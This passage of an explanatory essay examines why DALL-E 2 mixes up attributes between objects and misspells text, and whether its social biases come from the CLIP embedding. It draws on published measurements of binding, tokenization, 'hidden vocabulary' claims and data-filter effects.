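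Some of the information does seem to be missing in crowded scenes. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured binding information in bits, as the reduction in uncertainty about which objects are present. Their scenes had 18 objects, each with one of eight colours and one of eight shapes. They first tested DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions:

| Representation | Method of reading it | Binding information recovered |
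|---|---|---|
| Single summary vector | Linear probe | 14.3% |
| Single summary vector | Deep network | 48.5% |
| Patch features | Attention probe | 92.2% |

The patch features held nearly all the information, so the encoder had captured it. More than half of it was missing from the summary vector, or at least a deep network with 3 million parameters couldn't recover it. The difference between the first two rows also shows that much of what remained couldn't be read by simple addition.

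CLIP wasn't much better than DINOv2. In a related test with seven colours and seven shapes, Huang and colleagues excluded information about which colours and shapes were present and measured only what remained. DINOv2 scored 41.8%, while a CLIP model scored 47.7% at the same input size and 56.4% at a higher resolution. These figures probably overstate how well a single CLIP embedding would do, because the probe also received the average of the patch features.

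Koishigarina and colleagues found a similar decline as the number of objects grew. Their probes' accuracy on image embeddings fell from about 0.9 with two objects to around 0.6 with many, while accuracy on text embeddings stayed above 0.8. This suggests that the main problem with two cubes is probably how CLIP encodes the pairing of attributes with objects, although in a busy scene a good part of that pairing may be missing from the embedding.

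Spatial relations such as "on top of" have a further problem on the text side. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, changed one colour or one relation in a caption and checked whether a probe noticed. They trained the probe on unaltered captions, and the score is how often it named the new word, minus chance:

| Source of the probe's input | Colour | Relation |
|---|---|---|
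| CLIP's single text vector | 0.312 | 0.070 |
| Simple word counts | 0.332 | 0.372 |
| CLIP's vectors for the changed word itself | 0.917 | 0.930 |

The single text vector preserves information about colours nearly as well as word counts do, but it loses most of the information about relations. CLIP's representation at the word itself contains that information, but CLIP loses it when summarising the caption. These captions had five sentences each. When the caption contained only the altered sentence, the vector kept 52% of the word-count signal for relations, so less is lost for a short prompt like the one about the cubes.

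unCLIP doesn't depend entirely on this text vector, since its prior also receives the encoded caption. The prior could therefore work out which cube goes on top. But its target is still a CLIP image embedding, and a correct reading of the caption is of little use if the target barely reflects the difference.

### Can a single vector bind at all?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the problem is in the geometry and that no amount of training could fix it. They present a proof that a space like CLIP's can't represent basic image content and attribute binding at the same time. The proof has three main steps:

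1. An image of two objects should be similar to each of them and dissimilar to everything else. The best position for its embedding is then the sum of the two objects' embeddings, scaled to length 1.
2. Giving an object an attribute should move its embedding only slightly, in the direction of the attribute's text embedding.
3. If objects x and y are equally compatible with attributes a and b, the embedding of a scene with an x that is a and a y that is b is proportional to

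$$(1-\delta)\,\bigl(i(x)+i(y)\bigr)+p\,t(a)+q\,t(b)$$

Here i and t are the image and text embeddings, δ is small, and p and q set the strength of the attributes. Swapping the attributes gives the same sum, so the two scenes have the same embedding.

The proof assumes more than the task requires. To recognise what is in an image, a model only has to score the objects that are present higher than those that are absent. Kang and colleagues instead place the embedding where the difference between those scores is greatest. Many other positions would also rank the objects correctly, and they leave room to record which attributes belong to which object.

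A small example shows how. Let red be (1, 1, −1), blue (−1, −1, −1), top (1, 1, 1) and bottom (1, −1, −1). Adding all four gives (2, 0, −2), whichever colour is on top. But suppose the encoder first multiplies each colour by its position, entry by entry, and then adds the results:

- Red on top and blue at the bottom gives (1, 1, −1) + (−1, 1, 1) = (0, 2, 0).
- Blue on top and red at the bottom gives (−1, −1, −1) + (1, −1, 1) = (0, −2, 0).

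The two arrangements now point in opposite directions, in a space of only three dimensions.

Lo shows more generally that some set of embeddings can satisfy a modified version of all Kang and colleagues' conditions, so a proof that binding is impossible has to rest on an extra assumption. Uselis and colleagues also trained models from scratch on synthetic scenes. When the training data covered enough of the possible combinations, the models could bind combinations they had never seen. Those models had learned to combine concepts by multiplication, much as in the example above.

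Lo proves a limit for encoders that build a description from nested parts and average at every level. If each level combines b parts, a swap at depth D makes a difference of $2b^{-D}$. With two parts per level, the difference falls from 1 at the first level to 1/4 at the third. This may matter for captions such as the one with the ball, pyramid, car and toaster, but a caption with two cubes needs only one level.

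Geometry doesn't seem to be the constraint in the CLIP models that people use. Lo measured the distance between a caption and its swapped version in 18 models, and compared it with the greatest distance possible given how those models treat similar captions. All 18 were at about 25–35% of that limit. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned with swapped captions, was the highest.

Kang and colleagues' practical remedy is useful even if their proof is overstated. They kept CLIP's separate vectors for words and image patches and trained a small network to compare them. This raised accuracy from 20.2% to 39.9% on a benchmark of coloured shapes where guessing gets 25%. The improvement is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that patch features retain information about which attributes belong to which objects that is lost in a single vector.

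### Is the embedding too small?

The writer Gwern Branwen offered an early explanation in a comment on *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*. He pointed out that the objects in bad DALL-E 2 pictures were usually well drawn but badly organised. He thought the decoder was working properly but that CLIP had given it "the wrong blueprint". He argued that a fixed-size embedding must capture a caption less well as the caption gets more detailed. He added that CLIP's training rarely includes two images with the same objects in different relations, so the training does little to teach CLIP the difference.

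The first reason can't explain the mistakes with the cubes. The autoregressive prior's tokens can hold up to 3,190 bits, and one bit is enough to record which of two colours is on top. Even matching 100 different colours to 100 different objects would take only about 525 bits, because there are 100! possible ways to do it and log₂(100!) ≈ 525. The first reason would apply at some greater level of detail, since no finite code can hold unlimited detail.

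The tokens have to describe the whole picture as well as its colours. The prior also keeps only the coordinates that vary most between pictures, which could work against binding, because CLIP's training does little to make the embedding change much when two objects swap colours. The code could therefore leave out the bit that records which object has which colour, even with ample room for it. The reconstructions suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, because they mixed up attributes without using the prior.

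Other evidence counts against embedding size as the cause. Lo shows that a scene of k objects can need as few as 2k dimensions, or four for two cubes, while unCLIP's embeddings have 1,024. Garg and Shani found the same loss of relations in CLIP models with wider text vectors.

Gwern's second reason holds up much better. It is the same point as in the worked batch, and the experiments with swapped captions support it. His argument about the wrong blueprint is also consistent with the reconstructions. The damage is reversible in principle because the decoder also receives the caption, although he thought it was "irreversible".

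### Why doesn't the caption correct the error?

Ramesh and colleagues hoped that the decoder's caption input would help it bind attributes to objects, but they report that it "offers little help in this regard". They don't explain this or publish a separate measurement of it. The reasons below are inferences from how they trained the decoder.

The decoder probably makes these mistakes partly because it got little practice relying on captions. In training, it seldom had to work from a caption without an embedding, and the embedding already conveys most of what a typical caption does, including the objects, setting and style. The caption adds information only in the fairly rare cases where it specifies a detail that the embedding lacks. GLIDE had to get everything from the caption, so its training pushed it much harder to learn how the words fit together.

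The noisy image also makes the caption less useful during training. At most noise levels, the image still shows a reddish patch above a bluish one, so the decoder doesn't need the caption to determine which cube is red. The caption matters mainly at the noisiest steps, where the arrangement is still unclear, and those steps contribute only part of the average loss. GLIDE has the same difficulty, but it has no embedding to provide the rest of the scene, so it still has to rely on the caption at those steps.

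Another problem arises when the prior supplies the embedding. During training, the embedding came from the image that the decoder had to reconstruct, while the caption came from the internet and could be vague or wrong. When the two conflicted, the embedding was usually more accurate, so the decoder should have learned to rely on it more than on the caption. If the prior then produces an embedding that suggests a blue cube on top, the decoder will tend to follow it, even though the caption is now more reliable.

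## Why can DALL-E 2 not spell?

DALL-E 2 draws convincing letters but rarely puts the right ones in the right order, probably for two reasons. The system splits captions into tokens that hide how words are spelt, and the CLIP image embedding seems to encode letters too imprecisely to make up for this. There is good experimental evidence for the first cause, but the evidence for the second is more indirect.

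### Nearly English

Ramesh and colleagues gave unCLIP the caption "A sign that says deep learning." The results look like real signs, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 develops a hidden vocabulary* reads two of them as "Deinp Lerpt" and "Diep Deep". *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* reports the same pattern in the production system, where most letters were recognisable and their order was closer to English than chance would produce, but whole words came out right only by luck. The exception was "STOP" on a stop sign. Photos of stop signs are so common and so alike that a model can learn the whole sign as a picture, without learning to spell.

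Researchers and users suggested four explanations, which lead to different predictions:

- **The embedding.** Ramesh and colleagues think the CLIP embedding may not "precisely encode" the spelling of text in a picture. If so, GLIDE should spell better than unCLIP, and the decoder should garble a sign even when the embedding comes from a photo of a correctly spelt one.
- **The tokens.** They add that byte-pair encoding, the method that splits captions into tokens, probably makes the problem worse. Other generators that use such tokens should then misspell words too, and a text encoder that receives individual letters should help.
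- **The training images.** Gwern Branwen, in his comment on *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, suggested that OpenAI's licensed commercial images might contain little text. In that case GLIDE should spell no better than unCLIP when trained on the same images, and adding pictures with text should fix the fault.
- **The size of the model.** The post itself guessed that a larger version of the same design would eventually learn to spell.

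### CLIP can read

CLIP recognizes written words rather well, so blaming its embedding for DALL-E 2's poor spelling seems odd at first. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) described single units in CLIP's image encoder that respond to one idea in several forms. OpenAI gives the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. This makes CLIP easy to fool with a typographic attack, in which someone puts a written label on an object and CLIP names whatever is written on the label instead of the object.

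Ramesh and colleagues used such pictures to test their decoder. They asked CLIP to choose between three names for a Granny Smith apple, with and without a misleading label:

| Picture | "Granny Smith" | "iPod" | "Pizza" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple alone | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Apple labelled "iPod" | 0.02% | 99.98% | 0% |
| Apple labelled "pizza" | 94.33% | 0% | 5.66% |

They then decoded the embeddings. Even for the apple with the "iPod" label, the decoder kept drawing apples and never drew an iPod.

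The percentages exaggerate how far the label displaced the apple, because CLIP's low temperature magnifies small gaps in similarity. At a temperature of 0.01, odds of 99.98 to 0.02 require a similarity gap of only

$$0.01\times\ln\frac{99.98}{0.02}\approx0.085$$

The embedding can therefore be nearly as similar to "Granny Smith" as to "iPod". The classifier also has to choose among the three names, none of which describes an apple with a label on it. The decoder doesn't have to choose, so it can use everything in the embedding.

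Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, reached a similar result without a decoder. They took 180 photographs of 20 objects with misleading labels, and CLIP named the object correctly in 49.4% of them. Accuracy rose to 77.2% when they kept only directions in the embedding that they had trained to ignore written words, so the embedding still contained information about the object despite the label.

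The apple test shows that CLIP detected the word and that its embedding still represented the fruit. It shows less about spelling, because Ramesh and colleagues don't discuss whether the redrawn labels still read "iPod".

### Recognising a word and storing its letters

CLIP can recognise a word from partial information. Suppose a batch contains a photo of a "deep learning" sign, and the other captions are about dogs and soup. An embedding that records only a "d" at the start and "-ing" at the end is enough to pick the right caption, but drawing the sign correctly requires all 12 letters in order. As with the colours of the two cubes, CLIP's loss would strongly reward encoding the exact order only if another caption in the batch said something like "deep laerning".

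Training on web captions strongly favors recognizing words in images. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran text-recognition software on about 2 billion images from LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned web images. Text appeared in 54.6% of the images, and in about 60% of those, the caption repeated at least one word from the image exactly. CLIP can match these images to their captions by recognizing the shared word, whatever else the picture shows.

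To measure how much CLIP relies on text in images, Lin and colleagues erased it. The average similarity between image and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing patches in the shape of other images' text lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the words. They suggest that CLIP may treat text in a picture as a bag of words, much as it treats captions. They also trained new CLIP models on subsets of the data where captions often repeated words shown in the images. These models learned to spot text but were poor at ordinary image tasks.

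Captions probably repeat the text in their pictures more often in LAION-2B than in image-caption pairs generally, because its builders used CLIP to discard poorly matched pairs, and CLIP scores pairs higher when the picture and caption share words. OpenAI's own training sets may contain fewer such captions.

Materzyńska and colleagues tested whether CLIP recognises letters or only familiar words. They rendered strings on a plain background and had CLIP pick the string shown in each image from 20,000 options. It picked correctly for 76.4% of real words and 61.8% of nonsense strings of three to eight random letters, compared with 0.005% for guessing. CLIP had almost certainly never been trained on most of the nonsense strings, so its image embedding must record a good deal about individual letters.

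The letters are harder to pick out in a photo. When Materzyńska and colleagues printed nonsense strings over photos, the share that CLIP matched correctly fell to 48.5%. They then trained a projection that keeps only 64 directions of the 512-dimensional embedding, chosen to respond to written words, and CLIP matched 84.8% of the strings. The full embedding therefore already contained the information about the letters, mixed with information about the rest of the scene.

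This shows that a CLIP embedding contains some information about spelling, but choosing a string from a list is easier than writing it. Picking one of 20,000 strings takes about 14 bits of information, while eight random letters contain about 38, so an embedding could pass the test with less than half the information needed to write out a string that long. The autoregressive prior's tokens can hold 3,190 bits, and the 12 letters of "deep learning" need at most about 56, so capacity isn't the obstacle.

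Materzyńska and colleagues also used CLIP to steer a separate image generator towards a word. When they used only the 64 directions for written words, the pictures showed legible letters but frequent mistakes. A picture can apparently get close to a word's embedding without spelling it correctly, although some of the mistakes may come from the generator.

This fits Ramesh and colleagues' cautious wording about precision. The decoder could also cause spelling errors if the embedding holds the letters in a form the decoder never learned to use. Researchers could measure how much of the spelling survives by decoding the embeddings of photos with correctly spelt signs and checking each letter. Ramesh and colleagues didn't publish such a test.

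### How byte-pair encoding hides letters

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) builds a vocabulary of tokens from a training text. It starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours. Suppose a tiny text contains "deep" five times, "see" four times, "keep" three times and "sleep" twice:

1. The pair e + e occurs 14 times, more than any other, so "ee" becomes a token.
2. The pair ee + p now occurs 10 times, so "eep" becomes a token.
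3. The pair d + eep occurs five times, so "deep" becomes a token.

BPE now encodes "deep" as one token, "keep" as k + eep and "sleep" as s + l + eep. In a real vocabulary, most common words are single tokens and rare words are split into several.

The text network receives each token as an arbitrary number. If "deep" is number 812 and "eep" is number 640, the numbers contain no information about the three letters they share. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that each token must appear written out in training images before the model can learn to draw it. A picture of a sign that says "deep" helps the model learn to draw that word, but doesn't directly teach it how to draw the end of "keep".

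Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022), in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, measured how much text encoders know about spelling. They gave each one a word and trained a network on top of it to output the letters one by one. T5, the language model whose encoder Google used in Imagen, receives tokens. ByT5 is a related model that receives text byte by byte, so it has direct access to the letters. The table gives the percentage of words spelt correctly, with the encoders themselves frozen:

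| Model | Most common 1% of words | Words in the 10–20% band | Rarest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, smallest tested | 14 | 35 | 29 |
| T5, largest | 66 | 73 | 65 |
| ByT5, smallest tested | 97 | 96 | 97 |
| ByT5, largest | 98 | 98 | 98 |

The smallest ByT5 has 300 million parameters and the largest T5 has 11 billion, so access to letters mattered far more than size. The small T5 did worst on the most common words, whereas language models usually do better on common words. Liu and colleagues attribute this to tokenization, since T5 represents 87% of those words as single tokens.

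They then trained all of the largest T5, including its encoder, on spelling. Accuracy rose from 65% to 90% on rare words, but only from 66% to 68% on the most common words. Rare words break into pieces whose spelling the model can learn from other words in the training set, while a common word with its own token shares no pieces with those words. This is good support for Ramesh and colleagues' point that a model has to learn the spelling of each token separately.

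Tokenization doesn't remove all information about spelling, however. In Materzyńska and colleagues' matching test, CLIP's text encoder received nonsense strings as tokens and still placed most of them close to their images. Random letters mostly break into very short tokens, so these strings are an easier case than a common word like "learning".

### Generators that receive letters

Liu and colleagues also trained five image generators on the same images for the same number of steps, changing only the text encoder. Two used T5, two used ByT5, and one combined the largest T5 encoder with a small ByT5. For each of 500 words, every generator made four pictures of a sign with that word on it, and text-recognition software checked the spelling.

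The generators with access to letters beat those with T5 by more than 25 percentage points on common words and more than 30 on rare ones. The best results were 94% for common words and 83% for rare ones, compared with 75% and 47% for systems without access to letters. The software probably understated the difference. In a small manual check of pictures it had marked wrong, 34% of those from the largest ByT5 generator were right, against 9% for its T5 counterpart.

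Only the T5 generators made errors such as "demonstrafied" for "demonstrated" or "accomidate" for "accommodate". They also put regular endings on irregular verbs, such as "fighted" for "fought", in 11% of samples for 23 such verbs. A model makes these errors when it represents a word's meaning or sound and has to infer the letters. All the generators sometimes dropped, repeated or merged letters, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the picture network's trouble with layout.

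None of these generators used a CLIP image embedding, so tokens alone can cause misspelling. They also made 64 × 64 pictures, as unCLIP's decoder does, but could still write a word on a sign. Low resolution may ruin small print in DALL-E 2's pictures, but it doesn't explain the misspelling "Deinp Lerpt".

The same results suggest that tokens don't explain the whole problem. A generator without access to letters could still spell up to 75% of common words correctly, and "deep" and "learning" are both common. DALL-E 2 seems to have done far worse. Part of the difference could come from the text encoder, because CLIP's is much smaller than T5's. Liu and colleagues' generators were also trained on many images containing text. Of 100 training images the researchers inspected, about 71 contained text, and about 60 had text that corresponded to the caption.

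The ByT5 generators, which received only letters, followed general prompts less well. In 60% of cases, raters thought the largest T5 generator matched the caption better. ByT5 generators were more likely to leave out an object or a requested colour, perhaps because ByT5 had been trained on much less English. The combined encoder largely avoided this problem and kept the better spelling.

### The first DALL-E could spell better

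The first DALL-E also used BPE, according to Liu and colleagues. Yet OpenAI's demonstrations of it included text on teapots and storefronts. Gwern called that text imperfect but thought DALL-E 2's was much worse, and said the first DALL-E would at least have spelt "Avengers" correctly. He gave no counts, and demonstrations usually show a system at its best. If he is right, BPE can't explain why DALL-E 2 spells worse than the first.

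His suggestion about training images doesn't explain the decline well either. The misspelt signs in the paper presumably come from the research models, whose decoder was trained on the same images as the first DALL-E. A shortage of text in its training images could still have made the production system worse at spelling. OpenAI selected those images partly for aesthetic quality, which might well have removed screenshots, adverts and other pictures with a lot of writing.

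Models that receive tokens spell better when they are larger. T5's accuracy on common words rose from 14% to 66% between the smallest and largest versions, and Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, spelt at least 99% of English words correctly in every frequency band. Liu and colleagues call this the "spelling miracle", because the model has to infer the letters from how people use the words. But Gwern noted that another writer, Nostalgebraist, had got excellent text from a small specialised model. Gwern later edited his comment on *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* to say that by late 2023 most researchers accepted scale and tokenisation as the explanation for bad text in images.

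That may be the right explanation for image generators in general and still leave out something specific to DALL-E 2. unCLIP has two routes by which the spelling of a word could reach the picture:

- The decoder receives the caption directly, but as tokens, and its training gave it little reason to rely on the caption.
- The prior also receives tokens. It has to work out the letters from them and then express those letters in a CLIP image embedding, which may record them only roughly.

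The first DALL-E and GLIDE generated images without an image embedding, so training put more pressure on them to learn how each token looks in writing. This would explain why DALL-E 2 spells worse than a predecessor with the same kind of tokens, but it is an inference from the design.

Gwern proposed testing this by giving GLIDE the same prompts. If GLIDE spelled much better, that would suggest the unCLIP design was the cause, and if it spelled equally badly, that would suggest the training images were. But users had no access to OpenAI's full GLIDE model, and Ramesh and colleagues show the "deep learning" sign only for unCLIP, so there is no comparison with GLIDE for text like the one for the cubes.

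### Does the gibberish mean anything?

Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, argued that the misspelt text wasn't random. They asked DALL-E 2 for pictures containing text, such as "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles", copied out the gibberish by hand and used it as a new prompt. Some of the strings produced recognisable subjects:

| Gibberish prompt | What DALL-E 2 drew |
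|---|---|
| Vicootes | Vegetables |
| Apoploe vesrreaitais | Birds, sometimes flying insects |
| Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons | Bugs or pests about half the time, otherwise mostly other animals |
| Wa ch zod ahaakes rea | Seafood |

The last string came from a picture of two whales talking about food. Joining the bird and bug strings with "eating" produced some pictures of birds eating bugs. Daras and Dimakis concluded that DALL-E 2 had developed a hidden vocabulary. They conjectured that CLIP's text encoder places a string like "Apoploe vesrreaitais" close to "bird", and warned that people could use such strings to get around prompt filters. They acknowledged that many strings gave unrelated pictures and that finding reliable ones took a lot of experimentation.

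Other users soon questioned the claim. The researcher Benjamin Hilton added "3D render" to the bug string and got sea creatures and rocks, according to Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand*. Felton (2022) reports in *Text To Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims* that Hilton also repeated the whale test and got the text "Evve waeles". Hilton took this for nonsense or a corruption of "whales", and thought Daras had been lucky that Daras's string produced food. But he conceded that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" gave birds every time. Bach (2022) also accepted that result but called its connection to the text in the pictures spurious, because DALL-E 2 writes different strings each time.

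A string can produce consistent pictures without belonging to a hidden vocabulary. *DALL·E 2’s Emergent Vocabulary* points out that BPE might split "apoploe" into apo + plo + e. If such pieces are common in the Latin names of birds, the string could end up near "bird". The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* notes the resemblance to Apodidae, the scientific name of a family of birds, and adds that DALL-E 2 has to draw something for any prompt, even a meaningless one. It considers neither explanation complete, partly because deleting single characters from the gibberish changed the pictures in very specific ways. BPE might account for some of those changes, since removing one letter can change how the whole word splits.

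The evidence that DALL-E 2's written gibberish expresses the subject of the picture is much weaker. Daras and Dimakis didn't compare it with similar nonsense that DALL-E 2 hadn't written, so we can't tell how often a match would occur by chance. They were also generous about what counted as a match. When a string from the farmers' conversation about vegetables produced images of birds, they suggested the farmers were discussing birds that interfere with their crops.

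If DALL-E 2 had a stable vocabulary, it should also produce similar strings for similar requests, but the two pictures of whales contained "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea" and "Evve waeles". The second looks like a failed attempt at "whales", much as "Deinp Lerpt" looks like a failed attempt at "deep learning".

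## Do the biases in the DALL-E 2 system card come from the CLIP embedding?

Most of DALL-E 2's social biases probably don't come from the CLIP embedding. They seem to start in DALL-E 2's training images, and OpenAI found that its data filters could make them worse. Generators without a CLIP image embedding have similar biases, so the embedding isn't needed to produce them. It could still strengthen or weaken them, and there are reasons to expect either.

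### What the system card describes

Mishkin, Ahmad and colleagues wrote the system card, "DALL·E 2 Preview: Risks and Limitations", which OpenAI published in April 2022. In February, OpenAI had invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). The researchers recommended limiting the first release to trusted users, and OpenAI began with about 400 people. Jang reports that OpenAI also asked early users not to share photorealistic pictures of faces.

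The best-known examples in the card come from short prompts that leave race and gender open:

| Subject of the prompt | What DALL-E 2 drew |
|---|---|
| CEO | White-passing men in business suits |
| Builder | Mostly men |
| Nurse or personal assistant | Women |
| Flight attendant | Mostly women |
| Wedding | Mostly Western-style weddings |

The descriptions of the CEOs, nurses and assistants come from Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist*, and the others come from Gizmodo. "White-passing" means viewers would generally take the person for white. Examples like these show the direction of a bias but not how often it occurs.

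Mishkin and colleagues warn that DALL-E 2 can reinforce stereotypes, erase or denigrate groups of people, and give some of them "disparately low quality performance". A strong default also makes some users work harder than others. Someone who wants a white male CEO can type "a CEO" and take the first picture. If only one picture in 20 shows a woman, a user who wants one has to generate 20 on average, or learn to specify gender in the prompt.

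The card attributes these problems to biases in the training data and "the way in which the model is trained". The second phrase could cover the data filters, the CLIP target and much else. OpenAI called the analysis preliminary.

### Measurements by outside researchers

Generated people have no actual gender or ethnicity, so researchers have to classify them by appearance, and the counts depend partly on the raters or software they use.

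According to Leppalampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2026), Sun and colleagues found that DALL-E 2 shows too few women in male-dominated occupations and too many in female-dominated ones. A general shortage of women in the training images can't explain this, because it would reduce the number of women in both kinds of occupation. The system seems to exaggerate the associations between gender and work.

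*A Friendly Face* (2023) tested prompts about personality and status instead of occupations. The prompts came from a theory in social psychology that sorts judgements of people into three dimensions: agency, beliefs and communion (roughly, warmth and honesty). These break down into 16 pairs of opposite traits, such as powerful and powerless, or sincere and dishonest. The researchers asked for a person with each trait and recorded the apparent demographics of the people in the pictures. Many of the results resembled stereotypes documented in psychology, though the trends differed between generators.

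This design has an advantage over occupational prompts, where mostly male pictures of builders can be defended by pointing out that most builders are men. No similar statistic justifies giving "a dishonest person" a particular skin colour.

Generators with quite different designs share biases. Google's Imagen uses neither CLIP image embeddings nor CLIP's text encoder, yet Saharia and colleagues, who built it, reported that it tends to draw people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes about occupations. *Social Biases Text To Image Generation* (2023), which studies DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, points out that these two systems and Imagen all learned from huge amounts of data from the internet.

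*DALL-Eval* (2022) comes closer to a direct comparison. It tested three open models with prompts such as "a person who works as a nurse":

- Karlo, which follows the unCLIP design and generates a CLIP image embedding first.
- Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP's text encoder but doesn't generate an image embedding.
- minDALL-E, a small model based on the first DALL-E, which also has no image embedding as a target.

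All three models drew more men than women overall, but the size and direction of the gender bias in particular occupations varied between models. They also gave people similar skin tones whatever the occupation. They scored about the same on a measure of how unevenly their pictures covered a ten-point skin-tone scale, though minDALL-E's coverage was slightly more even.

If generating a CLIP embedding were a major cause of bias, Karlo would probably stand out as more biased than the other models, but it doesn't. This is weak evidence because the models were trained on different image datasets. Karlo's embedding could have made its biases worse while better training data offset this.

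### What filtering did to GLIDE

OpenAI's own experiment has better controls. To check its filters for violent and sexual images, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The filters worked, but they also unexpectedly increased the share of men drawn for the prompt "a ceo", from a majority to almost all.

OpenAI suggests two reasons. The dataset may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, so a filter for sexual images removes more pictures of women. The filters may also be biased, mistaking harmless pictures of women for sexual ones more often than those of men. OpenAI had set them to catch nearly all violent and sexual images, even if they also removed many harmless ones, so they could make many such mistakes.

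The filters worked only on images, but every image had a caption, so OpenAI could count words before and after filtering. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. This supports the explanation, but the difference is too small to account for the CEOs on its own. If the two words were equally common at first, the share of "woman" among them would fall only to

$$\frac{0.86}{0.86+0.94}\approx 47.8\%$$

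The odds of "man" over "woman" rise by a factor of about 1.09. OpenAI didn't publish counts for the CEO pictures, but going from, say, 70% men to 95% would multiply the odds by about 8. The filters may have removed a much larger share of the pictures that matter for this prompt, such as women in office clothes. Or OpenAI may have looked at too few pictures to measure the change well.

Neither model had a CLIP image embedding as its target, but the male default was still present, and filtering made it stronger. This is the clearest evidence that the embedding isn't necessary for the kind of bias Mishkin and colleagues describe.

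The CLIP embedding may still contribute to these biases. OpenAI's published experiment on social bias compares GLIDE models only with each other, so it can't show whether generating from the embedding makes a difference. Ramesh and colleagues did compare unCLIP with GLIDE on attribute binding, and they found a difference there.

### Guidance can exaggerate a stereotype

Nichol and colleagues found other biases in a smaller GLIDE model, with 300 million parameters, which they released to the public. They had removed pictures of people from its training data, but it still drew more pink toys and stuffed animals for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys". A request for "a religious place" often produced Western stereotypes. Removing pictures of people evidently doesn't remove social bias, because pictures of toys and buildings contain it too.

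Nichol and colleagues also observed that classifier-free guidance made the biases stronger. The cause is the same as in the roses example, where guidance turned a modest majority of front views into a large one.

Suppose the training pictures contain equal numbers of men and women, but 70% of those with the caption "a CEO" show men. A picture of a man is then 7/3 times as likely as a picture of a woman to have that caption. Without guidance, 70% of the generated CEOs will be men. With a guidance scale of 3, the odds of a man become (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, and 93% will be men.

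By the same calculation, guidance raises the share of women in pictures of nurses from 70% to 93%. Guidance therefore produces the pattern that Sun and colleagues found, with too few women in one group of occupations and too many in the other. This happens even without a CLIP embedding, and even if the training images reflect the real workforce exactly.

### Reweighting the data

OpenAI then tried to undo the side effects of filtering by reweighting the training loss. Its example is a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If the filters remove 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, two-thirds of the remaining pictures are cats. Doubling the loss for each dog picture has the same effect as including it twice, so the model again learns from an even mix.

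To do this without choosing categories by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. The weight for a picture x is

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

In the example, dogs make up half of the unfiltered pictures and a third of the filtered ones. A good classifier would give a dog picture a 60% probability of coming from the unfiltered set (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.33)), which leads to a weight of 1.5. A cat picture gets a probability of about 43% and a weight of 0.75. Each dog picture therefore counts twice as much as each cat picture, as intended.

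OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier weak. A perfect one would learn exactly which pictures the filters remove, so every remaining picture would get the same weight and the method would correct nothing. The classifier has to detect that pictures of dogs have become rarer without detecting why a particular one passed the filters.

To compute training weights that correct for its data filters, OpenAI trained a linear probe on a small CLIP model. CLIP could therefore affect DALL-E 2's biases independently of the prior and the decoder. If a group of people doesn't stand out clearly in the CLIP embedding, the probe can't detect that the filters have removed too many of them. But the same would happen to a GLIDE model trained with these weights, so the unCLIP design wouldn't be the cause.

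The correction seems to have worked fairly well. After more training with the new weights, the filtered GLIDE model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples OpenAI had found. With reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values, and most of the other words OpenAI checked also moved closer to theirs.

At best, though, reweighting restores the balance of the original dataset, and a model trained on that dataset already produced more male CEOs than female ones. OpenAI says that fixing the original data is a harder problem and doesn't attempt it there. DALL-E 2 was trained with reweighting, so the defaults described in its system card presumably remained despite it. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI made the filters less selective, and the *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports less bias against generating women as a result.

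*A Friendly Face* reports that the research model's training images came from sources such as Wikipedia, the photo-sharing site Flickr and a collection called Conceptual Captions. The production system used a mixture of public and licensed images. Because OpenAI hasn't released either dataset, outsiders can't count how many of the CEOs pictured in them are men, or tell how much of DALL-E 2's bias is copied from the data and how much the system adds.

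### Is CLIP itself biased?

CLIP has social biases. Radford and colleagues tested it on FairFace, a racially balanced set of face photos. They added insulting labels to the ordinary ones CLIP could choose from. CLIP gave 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women a label related to crime, such as "thief". It gave 4.9% of all the photos a label for an animal, such as "gorilla". The rate of animal labels was about 14% for Black people and below 8% for every other group.

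These results measure how CLIP matches pictures with words, and they depend heavily on the choice of words. When Radford and colleagues added the label "child", CLIP made far fewer of these errors on young people.

An offensive label also doesn't mean that unCLIP's decoder would draw an offensive picture from the same embedding. The decoder drew apples from an embedding that CLIP classified as "iPod". The embedding of a photo of a man can be slightly closer to "thief" than to the other labels and still represent him accurately. To affect DALL-E 2's pictures, a bias in CLIP has to influence which embeddings the prior generates or how the decoder uses them.

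### How a default could enter through the prior

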